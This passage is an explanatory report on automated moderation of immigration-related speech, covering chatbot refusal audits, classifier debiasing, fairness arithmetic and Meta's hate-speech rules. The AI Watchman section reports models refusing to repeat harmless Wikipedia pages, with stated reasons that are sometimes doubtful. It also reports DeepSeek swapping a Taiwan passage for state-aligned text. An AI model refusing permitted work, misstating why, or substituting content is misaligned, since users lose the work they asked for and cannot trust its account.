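Sources also disagree about how much people are involved in appeals. Meta says people will keep playing a key role when users appeal disabled accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI.

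The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, could help settle some of this. Its co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. The Board has since had early, confidential access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it announces a report based on that access and asks the public for evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers.

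### Asking a chatbot to repeat Wikipedia

Outsiders can at least test the models that AI companies sell. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that sends the same texts to several models every week or two and records which texts each model refuses.

The team started with 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on the 421 topics and fixed the version of each so that later edits could not affect the results. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, which makes the subject of a page a more likely cause of any refusal than swearing or insults.

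The researchers gave each chatbot the words "repeat after me:" followed by the page. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". OpenAI's moderation endpoint doesn't generate replies, so it received only the page. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, received the pages in English and in Chinese translation. The table gives the results from summer 2025.

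| System | Pages refused or flagged | Refused or flagged on topics sensitive in China | Pages with inconsistent results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

DeepSeek's overall rate looks ordinary, but the model refused nearly a third of the pages on subjects such as freedom of speech in China. It was also the most consistent system, so a consistent model can still block political subjects heavily. Sometimes it replaced a text instead of refusing it. For example, when asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it wrote that the island is an "inalienable part of China".

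The fall from 3.9% to 1.2% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 looks like clear progress. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those, the rates are almost equal:

$$3.9\%\times(1-0.698)\approx 1.2\% \qquad\qquad 1.2\%\times(1-0.052)\approx 1.1\%$$

If length was the obstacle, GPT-5 mainly got better at handling long texts, and refusals for other reasons hardly changed. But there are reasons to doubt GPT-4.1's explanation. From mid-August, the team retried each length refusal with only the first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and counted it only if the model refused again. GPT-4.1 also refused to repeat the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, which it called a "very long, detailed, and sensitive passage", although it repeated longer texts in more than 380 cases. Its refusals were most common for pages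 about US political figures, most of all Joe Biden. If length was not the real reason for some of these refusals, GPT-5 improved more on political subjects than the second calculation suggests.

The way Dai and colleagues counted refusals also lowered GPT-5's refusal rate. They did not count replies that offered a summary, left out passages or stopped partway, even though a user who wanted the full text would not have received it. GPT-5 gave such replies more often.

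Some of GPT-5's stated reasons resemble errors that moderation systems make. It refused to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype" on the grounds that the page contains derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, which confuses mentioning an insult with using one. It also refused to repeat "Tech bro", which has a section on support for Donald Trump, on the grounds that it could not verify recent claims about real people, although it repeated many other pages with equally recent events.

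### Why the newer endpoint flagged more

The endpoint's results are the part of the study closest to ordinary moderation, since websites use the same service on users' posts. OpenAI still offered a legacy version, whose output matched results other researchers had recorded in July 2024. Of 3,774 entries (a page can count under more than one topic), the legacy version flagged 12 (0.32%) and the newer version flagged 90 (2.38%). Chance and Chang report that the newer version has the same base model as GPT-4o, so a capable language model evidently doesn't prevent this kind of flag.

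Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the newer version's flags. The flagged texts included biographical material about Biden describing the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter, an article on human rights violations in Turkmenistan, and articles about television police dramas.

Many of these flags are correct, because OpenAI defines "violence" as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes a fatal crash. The error arises when a site blocks content because it was flagged. A forum that only wants to stop hatred could ignore the violence category, which would remove most of these flags. A forum that blocks everything flagged could block news about migrants who drown at sea or refugees who describe a war.

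Immigration is one of the study's 52 categories and covers 12 topics, including unauthorised immigration and asylum seekers. The paper gives no refusal rate for this category, but it is not among the three most refused for any system, which is mildly reassuring. However, Islam and Muslim Americans were among the topics most often blocked when the team combined the endpoint with the GPT models to imitate ChatGPT.

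Even a published refusal rate would be weak evidence of how often a platform removes posts on immigration. AI Watchman measures whether a chatbot will reproduce an encyclopedia article. A model may refuse for reasons unrelated to hate speech rules, such as copyright, and might still classify the same text as permitted if asked. The articles are also far longer than most posts, so each is more likely to contain a passage about a death. They include neither the angry but permitted comments that make real moderation difficult nor the abuse that a system should catch. Removing a post also deprives its author of an audience, which is a different harm from refusing to reproduce an article that the user can read elsewhere.

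### Unannounced shifts on Israel and abortion

The study's repeated runs revealed changes OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that outside pressure over the war in Gaza may have prompted a policy change, but the evidence is weak. A topic has about ten pages at most, so the rise amounts to roughly four pages, and the August 18 run covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries. The paper reports no repeated tests of these pages.

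In the week of September 2, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing two (20%), "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1 reached 30% the following week. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researchers checked the shift by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Result in regular runs | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
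|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 repeats for "Abortion", the model did not openly refuse, but it still failed to repeat the page. The refusals were therefore not an accident of a single run. It is harder to establish whether they were new, because nobody had sent these pages 100 times in August. For example, at a refusal rate of 75%, a single run has a one-in-four chance of recording the page on anti-abortion movements as allowed, and that is apparently what happened.

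The evidence of a real change is stronger for the "Abortion" page, where one is likely. If GPT-4.1 had always refused that page 88% of the time, the chance of seeing no refusal would have been 12% in one earlier run and only 1.4% in two consecutive runs.

The cause is uncertain. On September 3, Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion medication, and Dai and colleagues raise a possible connection but call it speculation. GPT-5's explanations include the phrase "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which would fit a stricter rule on medical advice at least as well.

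### What a policy prompt gains and risks

Shifts like these matter more when a platform also uses the model to apply its rules. A policy prompt is attractive because people can read and change it. If a forum's prompt lists "deportation rhetoric" as hostility, a critic who sees it can object to the phrase, and the forum can delete it the same day. With a trained classifier, someone would first have to work out from its errors what it had learned about deportation, then collect new labels and retrain it.

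In their audit of reclaimed slurs, though, Chance and Chang found that adding definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. The models repeated the definitions' wording whichever way they decided. A user therefore can't assume that a model applied the site's policy just because its explanation uses the policy's exact terms.

The wording of a prompt can also change results substantially, as it did when GPT-5.2 labelled German comments on immigration using one question and then two. The choice of model matters at least as much, since systems disagree widely about the same hateful sentences. Two forums with the same published policy could therefore treat the same post about border control differently without their users knowing why.

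The same forum can also treat a post differently from one month to the next. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 gave inconsistent results on 62 pages, more than the 44 it refused in its largest recorded run, so most of its refusals were evidently unstable. On a platform, this instability would mean that one person's post stays up while another person's identical post comes down, with no political difference to explain it. Anyone who noticed only a few cases could mistake this for political bias.

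Services that supply "the latest" model add to this problem. OpenAI can change the model behind the name omni-moderation-latest, and Hartmann and colleagues object that sites and researchers would again depend on a tool its owner can alter or withdraw. Models that take a policy prompt, such as Llama Guard, avoid the fixed list of categories, but whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition and often keeps no record of earlier versions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models whose weights anyone can download, because a site can keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

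A site could also save every version of its prompt with a date. It could keep a fixed set of permitted posts, including calls for and against deportation, and run the set many times whenever the prompt or the model changes. One pass through the Wikipedia pages cost about $55 with GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 with GPT-5, so a hundred passes would be beyond most researchers' budgets. Posts are much shorter than encyclopedia articles, so repeated testing would be far more affordable for a platform than it was for the AI Watchman team.

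## Can the bias be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce a classifier's bias against posts that name a group, sometimes by a lot, but the best-known remedies have not removed it. Several of these remedies also let more abuse through or shift the errors to other harmless posts. Researchers measured most of these effects on small trained classifiers, and hardly any of the tests cover immigrants separately. There is less evidence on current language models, and it is mixed.

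### Adding harmless examples

If the word "gay" appears mostly in insults in a model's training data, the data needs more harmless text containing the word. Dixon and colleagues took this text from Wikipedia articles, assuming that published encyclopedia text is not toxic. They checked 1,000 passages, and 99.5% were harmless. For each affected word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of examples containing it down to the dataset's average, and did this separately for short and long comments.

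They then ran the classifier on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, with about 50 identity terms. For each term $t$, they measured how far its false positive rate lay from the overall rate, and added up the differences:

$$\sum_t |\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t|$$

This sum fell by 29%, and the corresponding sum for missed toxic sentences fell by 16%. The remedy barely affected performance on ordinary comments, where the chance that a toxic comment outscored a harmless one went from 96.0% to 95.9%. However, most of the disparity remained. The test terms included "Mexican" and "Muslim" but not "immigrant".

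Twitter tried a similar remedy on a model it was using. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that stopped Twitter from recommending high-scoring tweets to people who didn't follow the author, but did not delete them. The team expanded a training set of about 515,000 tweets with about 46,000 random tweets containing words that often set off false alarms. The model got better at handling some of the words and worse at others, and further experiments did not explain why. Overall accuracy fell by an amount small enough to be noise. The result may have been weaker than that of Dixon and colleagues because they added almost entirely harmless text, whereas annotators labelled about 8,000 of Twitter's extra tweets abusive.

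The words that caused false positives at Twitter included "Republican", "Democrat", "conservative", "socialist", "MAGA" and "vote". The team left political words out of its fix and named political bias as a subject for future work.

### Making the model look past the word

A cruder approach is to delete words that name social groups from every text before the model processes it. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues compared this with penalizing the model for relying on those words. They trained a classifier on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and selected 25 group words.

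During training, they estimated the importance $\phi(w)$ of each group word $w$ in a post. This is how much the hate score drops, on average, when the word is hidden and the words around it vary. Ordinary training minimises the model's prediction error, $\mathcal{L}'$. Kennedy and colleagues minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can reduce the second term only by finding its evidence elsewhere in the sentence. After training with the penalty, words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" mattered more.

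The researchers tested the models on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group words. They assumed the articles were not hateful. The figures are averages over ten training runs, and the last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | News articles flagged | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
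| Ordinary training | 22% | 33% | 9% |
| Group words deleted | 10% | 40% | 9% |
| Mild penalty | 17% | 31% | 9% |
| Strong penalty | 10% | 31% | 12% |

Deleting the words more than halved the wrong flags on news, but the model missed more hate because those words showed whom a post attacked. The strong penalty reduced wrong flags on news equally well without causing the model to miss more hate, but the model flagged more harmless Gab posts. A forum where people argue angrily about immigration probably resembles Gab more than the *New York Times*, so the mild penalty might work better there.

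In other tests, reducing bias meant missing more abuse. *UNMASK* (2026) compares a new debiasing method with three alternatives on comments about eight groups. For all eight groups, the new method was more accurate than the average of the alternatives on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 percentage points, and less accurate on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Overall accuracy differed by less than one point.

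### Choosing whose judgement to copy

A standard classifier learns one label per comment, even when annotators disagreed. *Jury Learning* (2022) introduces a model that predicts how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. A site chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws 100 such juries from the annotators, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and uses the median of those averages as the verdict.

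On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting one person's rating was 0.90 for a standard classifier and 0.61 for this model. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the groups an annotator belonged to had an overall error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals rate.

Sixteen people who moderate Discord or Reddit communities designed their own juries. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about more than usual. This figure counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the juries allowed more or less speech overall. The researchers promise a fair process but not fair outcomes, and they warn that a platform could use a jury to evade blame for its decisions.

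The annotators stated their race, politics, age and several other traits, but the paper does not list immigration background among them, so a site could not choose to put immigrants on the jury. Asking a language model to play an immigrant would be cheaper, but it might only change the kind of error. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), which gives personas to Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, hypothesizes that personas from the targeted group wrongly flag more posts, while personas from outside it miss more hate.

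### Better instructions and more context

A developer using a language model can try rewriting the prompt before retraining anything. This has sometimes worked well, as with the two-question prompt for German comments on immigration. It worked less well in the September 2026 tests by Wang and Song. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. When the researchers added a definition of hate speech to the prompt that explicitly protects sex, the gap fell to 6.7 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

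Hy4's stated reasons suggest that a longer list of protected groups doesn't help when the model classifies a sentence as an attack on only one person. It labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The list did matter for immigrants, because the definition omitted them and Hy4 then protected them less.

For video and audio posts, tone of voice is another source of evidence. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested toxicity classifiers on 1,954 clips in English and Spanish. When clips mentioned a group, a model given both the recording and the transcript wrongly flagged them less often than a version of the same model given only the transcript. Improving the classifier helped more than correcting transcript errors. But the model with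 audio had the lowest F1 of the four systems. Since its precision was higher than the transcript-only version's, it must have missed more of the toxic clips than that version did.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the confidence threshold for removing posts requires no retraining and works even when a site buys its moderation service from someone else. Meta has done this for some kinds of post. The site then wrongly removes fewer permitted posts on every subject, but it also leaves more abuse up.

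How high the threshold should be depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that a score $q$ is the true probability that a post breaks the rule, that a wrongful removal does harm $w$, and that a missed violation does harm $m$. Removing the post has an expected cost of $(1-q)w$, and leaving it up has an expected cost of $qm$. Removal is the better choice when

$$q>\frac{w}{w+m}$$

A site that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed insult should remove a post as an insult only when the estimated probability that it is one exceeds 0.8. Missing a threat may do more harm than a wrongful removal, in which case the threshold for threats should be below 0.5.

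This reasoning fails if a score of 0.8 corresponds to different likelihoods of toxicity on different subjects. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on 160,000 comments from news sites. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average across all comments, but by 7 points for comments that mentioned Muslims and 14 for those that mentioned Jews. Part of this difference is noise, because small samples inflate the measure and the test had only 83 comments that mentioned Jews. To the extent that the difference is real, a single threshold produces a different trade-off for each group.

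Setting a separate threshold for each group did not remove the bias here. The error rate for comments mentioning Muslims started 9.3 points above the rate for comments that named no group, and separate thresholds widened the gap to 11.2 points. Moving a threshold helps when a model overrates all comments about a group by a similar amount, but here most harmless comments scored near zero and a few scored very high.

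Surana also found that one remedy can undermine another. Reweighting makes rare kinds of comment, such as harmless comments about Muslims, count for more in training. It lowered the average score of those comments from 0.147 to 0.082 but raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 5.4%. A site that had set a threshold of 0.9 to protect speech would therefore wrongly remove roughly ten times as many harmless comments about Muslims after reweighting. Abuse also became harder to find. The chance that a toxic comment mentioning Christians outscored a harmless comment that named no group fell from 95% to 83%.

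A bias figure measured at a threshold of 0.5 is thus a poor guide to bias on a site that acts at 0.9. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warned that the choice of threshold "can drastically change results" and proposed measures that don't depend on it. But those measures can miss errors that occur at a particular threshold. By the ones Surana used, reweighting reduced the over-scoring of harmless comments about every group, but they didn't reveal the new errors above 0.9.

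Changing the model can also shift the balance between missed violations and wrong flags. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review, cites a test on 150,000 Reddit comments in which small models trained for the task had 25.7% higher recall on average than large language models used without such training. The test also showed a trade-off between recall and precision, so a site that switched models to raise recall might also get more wrong flags.

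### Sending uncertain posts to people

A site can let software decide the clear cases and have people read the rest. In Surana's test, the ordinary model made errors on 5.35% of 20,000 comments, or about 1,070. When it decided only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, it made errors on 0.75% of them, or about 105 of 14,000. People would have to read the other 6,000 and would make some mistakes of their own. On a site with a million posts a day, people would have to read 300,000 of them daily.

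Setting comments aside for review helped least where the bias was worst. Even with 30% of comments set aside, the error rate for comments mentioning white people remained 11.4 points above the rate for comments that named no group. For comments mentioning Muslims, the gap shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7. The model assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes, so they never reached a reviewer.

Newer models differ considerably in how well their stated confidence predicts errors. Wang and Song asked each of their four models how confident it was in each answer. For GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash, low confidence was a good sign of an error. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash reported confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its wrong answers, so a site that relied on low confidence to find errors would catch few of that model's mistakes.

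How a site handles flagged posts also determines whom the bias harms. Dixon and colleagues describe a model that scores every comment containing "gay" too highly. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias harms people who use the word. If the site reviews all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, those people may see their comments published sooner than everyone else's.

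### Why fairness measures conflict

Each of these remedies narrows some gap between groups, but a developer has to choose which gap to narrow. Equal flag rates are the easiest to check, but a system that flags nearly every comment also has them. One older language model in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) flagged comments mentioning Black people and comments mentioning white people at rates only 0.2 percentage points apart. Its accuracy was 29.5%, about the same as if it had called every comment toxic.

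More demanding measures of fairness can contradict one another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both findings could be true because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

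The same arithmetic applies to posts. Let $p$ be the share of posts on a subject that break the rule, $\mathrm{PPV}$ the share of flags that are right (precision), and $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of violations that the system catches. Correct flags then make up $p\times\mathrm{TPR}$ of all posts. Multiplying by $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ gives the wrong flags, and dividing by the share of permitted posts, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

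$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times\mathrm{TPR}$$

Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 80% on every subject. If 2% of posts about football break the rule, the false positive rate there is 0.41%. If 10% of posts about immigration do, it is 2.2%. Someone who writes a permitted post about immigration is then more than five times as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the system is equally precise on both subjects. Equalising the false positive rates makes the precision unequal instead:

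| With 80% of violations caught | Permitted posts flagged, football | Permitted posts flagged, immigration | Flags that are right, football | Flags that are right, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 0.41% | 2.2% | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false positive rate, low | 0.41% | 0.41% | 80% | 96% |
| Equal false positive rate, high | 2.2% | 2.2% | 42% | 80% |

The middle row is the most attractive, but it requires a model that is much better at separating abusive posts about immigration from acceptable ones. Raising the existing model's threshold for immigration posts would lower the false positive rate, but the system would then catch less than 80% of the abuse.

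In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about scores to which no threshold has been applied. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same probability of a violation in each group, the average score among rule-breakers is the same in each group, and the average score among everyone else is the same in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of violation. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing software with human moderators would not avoid the conflict.

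The mathematics explains some unequal error rates, but not all of them. In the German TikTok study, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about 74% of the non-hostile comments on border control. People had labelled a third of the comments on that topic hostile, compared with 23% of all comments. If the model's flags had been as precise on border control as they were overall (59%), the formula would give a false positive rate of about 34%, even if the model had caught every hostile comment. The higher rate of hostility therefore accounts for less than half of the 74%. The exact split is uncertain because the study had only 51 comments on border control.

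### Which equality matters, and to whom

For someone who writes a permitted post, the false positive rate matters more than precision because it is the chance that the post will be wrongly flagged. On a subject with a lot of abuse, precision can be high, meaning most flags are right, even when many permitted posts are removed.

People targeted by abuse care about how much of it stays up, and that can differ between topics even when the catch rates are equal. In the example, the system catches 80% of the abuse on both topics, but it misses 4,000 abusive posts per million about football and 20,000 per million about immigration. An immigrant reading posts about immigration therefore sees five times as much abuse as a football fan reading the same number of posts about football. To reduce immigrants' exposure to the same level, the site would have to catch 96% of the abuse about immigration,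 and with the same model it would wrongly flag more permitted posts.

A platform has reasons to prefer precision. Every wrong flag takes up a reviewer's time or leads to an appeal, and precision is easy to measure by checking a sample of removed posts. Measuring the false positive rate or the amount of missed abuse requires people to label a large random sample of all posts, most of them harmless. A company that reports only precision is therefore reporting the measure that is least expensive to produce. Precision can also be the same on two subjects even when the system wrongly flags a much larger share of the harmless posts about one of them.

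### What no remedy can decide

The main objection to this work is that it takes the moderation rule for granted. A more accurate classifier removes more of whatever the rule forbids, including calls for deportation if the rule counts them as hate. Chouldechova makes the general point that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 sentences wrong, about ten times as many as independent mistakes would produce. Of these, 24 were abuse aimed at individuals or at groups that the test's definition does not protect, such as "You are human garbage." Flagging them is an error under that definition but would be correct on a site that bans all personal abuse. Retraining the models could produce either result, but someone has to decide which one suits the site.

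Even a site with a settled rule has to choose a model, a threshold and a system of review, and these choices affect how many permitted posts it removes by mistake. Kennedy and colleagues trained all their models on the same labels, yet the models flagged between 10% and 22% of news articles. On a million posts with 2% violations, a false positive rate of 1% flags about 5,800 more permitted posts than a rate of 0.41%, whether the rule is strict or lenient. Users can read a published rule and object to it, but they usually can't see the threshold. A site could relax its written rule on immigration, lower its threshold at the same time, and end up removing more posts about immigrants than before.

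## How have platforms drawn the line on immigration speech?

Since at least 2017, Facebook has let people call for keeping migrants out and has protected migrants only from the most severe attacks. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, shortened the list of severe attacks and cut back automated enforcement. Meta has since reported far fewer wrongful removals, but none of its published figures measures how much abuse migrants now see.

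Meta's rules on immigration speech are unusually well documented because journalists obtained early training documents for moderators, and the Oversight Board describes some of the company's unpublished guidance in its rulings.

### A partly protected group

Facebook created a "quasi-protected" category for migrants after large numbers of Syrians began arriving in Europe. The ProPublica investigation *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) revealed the rules that moderators followed at the time. Moderators had to remove calls for violence against migrants and dehumanising generalisations about them, but not calls for their exclusion, according to a passage quoted in Lange's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech*. A user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because the ban on comparing them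 to filth covered only nouns. The leaked slides also allowed users to curse at migrants, according to Mic's *Facebook moderators are trained to protect "white men" and not "black children"*.

Facebook also left many subgroups unprotected. It protected white men, because race and sex were both protected characteristics, but not black children, because age was not. ProPublica later reported that the company added age after the investigation. The subgroup rule also affected immigration debates. As a presidential candidate, Donald Trump posted a call to ban Muslims from entering the United States, which appeared to break Facebook's rule against calls to exclude a religious group. ProPublica's sources, quoted in Colorlines' *The 3 Quotes You Have to Read*, said that Mark Zuckerberg allowed the post as part of political discourse. One source added that "Muslim immigrants" might have counted as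 an unprotected subgroup.

In December 2024, Meta's hate speech policy still gave migrants only partial protection, but Meta had expanded its definition of a severe attack to include saying that a fully or partly protected group has bad hygiene. That is close to the word "filthy," which moderators left up in 2017.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced looser rules and narrower enforcement under the title "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", and renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct". The policy has two tiers. Tier 1 protects people from attacks based on a protected characteristic or immigration status, while Tier 2 covers only protected characteristics. When Meta moves a kind of attack from Tier 1 to Tier 2, migrants therefore lose protection from it, but religious groups such as Muslims do not.

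Meta did this with accusations of lesser crimes such as theft, and with insults about dirtiness. It also dropped comparisons to faeces and disease from Tier 1. In Meta's current text, Tier 1 still bans comparing migrants to insects, animals or microbes, calling them sexual predators or violent criminals, and hoping that they die or fall ill. A separate policy still bans threats of violence against migrants.

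The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) describes another change, which appears only in Meta's internal guidance. Moderators used to remove unqualified statements that a group commits serious crimes. They now leave up any statement about a group's behaviour, even if it covers the whole group, and remove only statements about what the group inherently is. The table applies the old and new rules to some invented posts.

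| Post | December 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "All migrants are cockroaches" | Banned | Banned |
| "All migrants are murderers" | Banned | Banned |
| "All migrants murder people" | Banned | Allowed |
| "All migrants are thieves" | Banned | Allowed |
| "All migrants are filth" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Some migrants are murderers" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Keep migrants out" | Allowed | Allowed |
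| "We should deport people who entered illegally" | Allowed | Allowed |

The current rule treats "filth" more leniently than the 2017 rule did. It still depends on grammar, but now distinguishes nouns from verbs rather than nouns from adjectives. The Board found that the distinction between "murderers" and "murder" causes "significant confusion", since either can dehumanise a group. The distinction is also hard for software to enforce, because a classifier trained to recognise hostility would probably give the second and third posts in the table similar scores, and so remove both or neither.

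The new text is less clear about nationality, which is a fully protected characteristic. Tier 2 gives "No X allowed!" as an example of a banned call for exclusion. But Meta also added an explanation that people sometimes call for exclusion when discussing immigration, and that its policies allow for this. The detailed rules make exceptions for gender and sexual orientation but not for immigration. Two moderators, or two language models with the same policy prompt, could reasonably disagree about whether "No more Mexicans" is allowed in an argument about the border.

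Ortutay (2025) wrote for the Associated Press that Meta was following Elon Musk's X in loosening its rules. YouTube treats immigration status like religion, so users cannot insult migrants in terms that the site would forbid for Muslims.

Meta narrowed its automated enforcement at the same time. It now focuses its own searches for rule-breaking posts on illegal content and severe violations, and relies more on user reports for the rest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. These changes matter more for the deportation post in the table than the new wording does. Both versions of the policy allow the post, so it could be removed only by mistake, and higher thresholds make that less likely.

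### When does a post attack most immigrants?

Tier 1 applies only to attacks on more than half of a group. In April 2025, the Oversight Board split over how to apply this condition to a German post (*Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants*, 2025). A Facebook page published the post shortly before the June 2024 European Parliament elections. It showed an apparently AI-generated blonde woman holding up her hand, with text telling people to stop coming to Germany because the country needs no more "gang rape specialists". Smaller text gave the address of an article on the German parliament's website about non-German suspects in gang rapes.

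One user reported the post, and Meta left it up. Meta instructs moderators to allow a post when it is unclear whether the attack covers more than half of the group, and it said it was unclear whether this one meant all, most or some migrants. A majority of the Board disagreed, reasoning that without a word such as "some" the phrase described immigrants in general. A minority said that the post neither stated nor implied that most immigrants are rapists, and that migration and crime were a valid election topic.

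An unqualified plural doesn't specify how many members of a group it describes. "Germans drink beer" can be true even though many Germans don't. Moderators therefore need a default interpretation for posts of the form "immigrants are rapists". Meta's default leaves more abuse up, while the opposite default would remove more posts by people who meant "some" but didn't write it.

The Board's majority asked Meta to reverse its default. Meta declined on its page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), arguing that the change would restrict legitimate speech and place "an undue expectation on users to explain their positions". The Board's minority had made nearly the same objection.

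The Board ruled on a Polish post in the same decision. Confederation, a far-right alliance, had published a meme on its official page in which a Black man walks up behind Prime Minister Donald Tusk. In the text, the speaker has brought "the murzyn from the immigration pact". "Murzyn" is a Polish word for a Black person, and the pact is the European Union's agreement on migration. The post received about 170,000 views, and ten users reported it. Meta left it up because "murzyn" was not on its list of slurs. It had considered the word in 2023 but decided that its use was historically neutral, and feared that moderators would wrongly remove similar words.

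A majority of the Board called the word a slur. They noted that it once also meant "slave" and that the Polish Language Council had advised against using it in public in 2020. The minority accepted that the word may offend people but wanted clearer evidence that it inherently intimidates them. The majority wrote that Meta's rules would have permitted the post without that word, and nobody on the Board objected to the post's politics as such. The Board ordered Meta to remove both posts. Meta agreed and began assessing whether to add the word to its list.

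Meta had not prioritised the users' reports or appeals for review, and it did not tell the users this. The Board warned that this problem could grow now that Meta relies more on user reports.

### What automated review left up during the UK riots

In the summer of 2024, a teenager killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, England. False rumours that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed in which crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed migrants. The Board examined three Facebook posts from that week:

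- A text told people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" live.
- An apparently AI-generated image showed a giant white man in a British flag T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men, with a time and place to gather in Newcastle.
- Another such image showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying blond toddler past the Houses of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben.

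Users reported all three posts. Meta's automated systems found no violation, either initially or on appeal. No person at Meta looked at the posts until the Board selected them. Meta then removed the text post but defended leaving up both images. It argued that the first image contained no threat or target, and that the second referred to the specific man whom rumours had blamed for the killings.

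The Board overruled Meta on all three posts, with no recorded dissent. It found the first image an obvious call to join the violence, because it appeared after days of riots and included a hashtag that people had used to organise them. The second image could hardly depict the Southport attack, which involved one attacker and three girls and happened in a different town.

The Board chooses cases that raise important questions, so three posts can't show how often automated review fails. Still, a reader needs no knowledge of British politics to recognise a call to burn down people's homes. Meta's rules and thresholds were stricter before January 2025, when all of this happened, but they evidently did not ensure that its systems caught serious abuse.

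A Meta spokesperson said that a taskforce had removed thousands of posts during the UK riots, according to *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), Meta said it would test whether its rules could list visual signs that an image accuses a group of serious crime, but that a complete list would be difficult to write without catching permitted images.

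### Two cases from 2026

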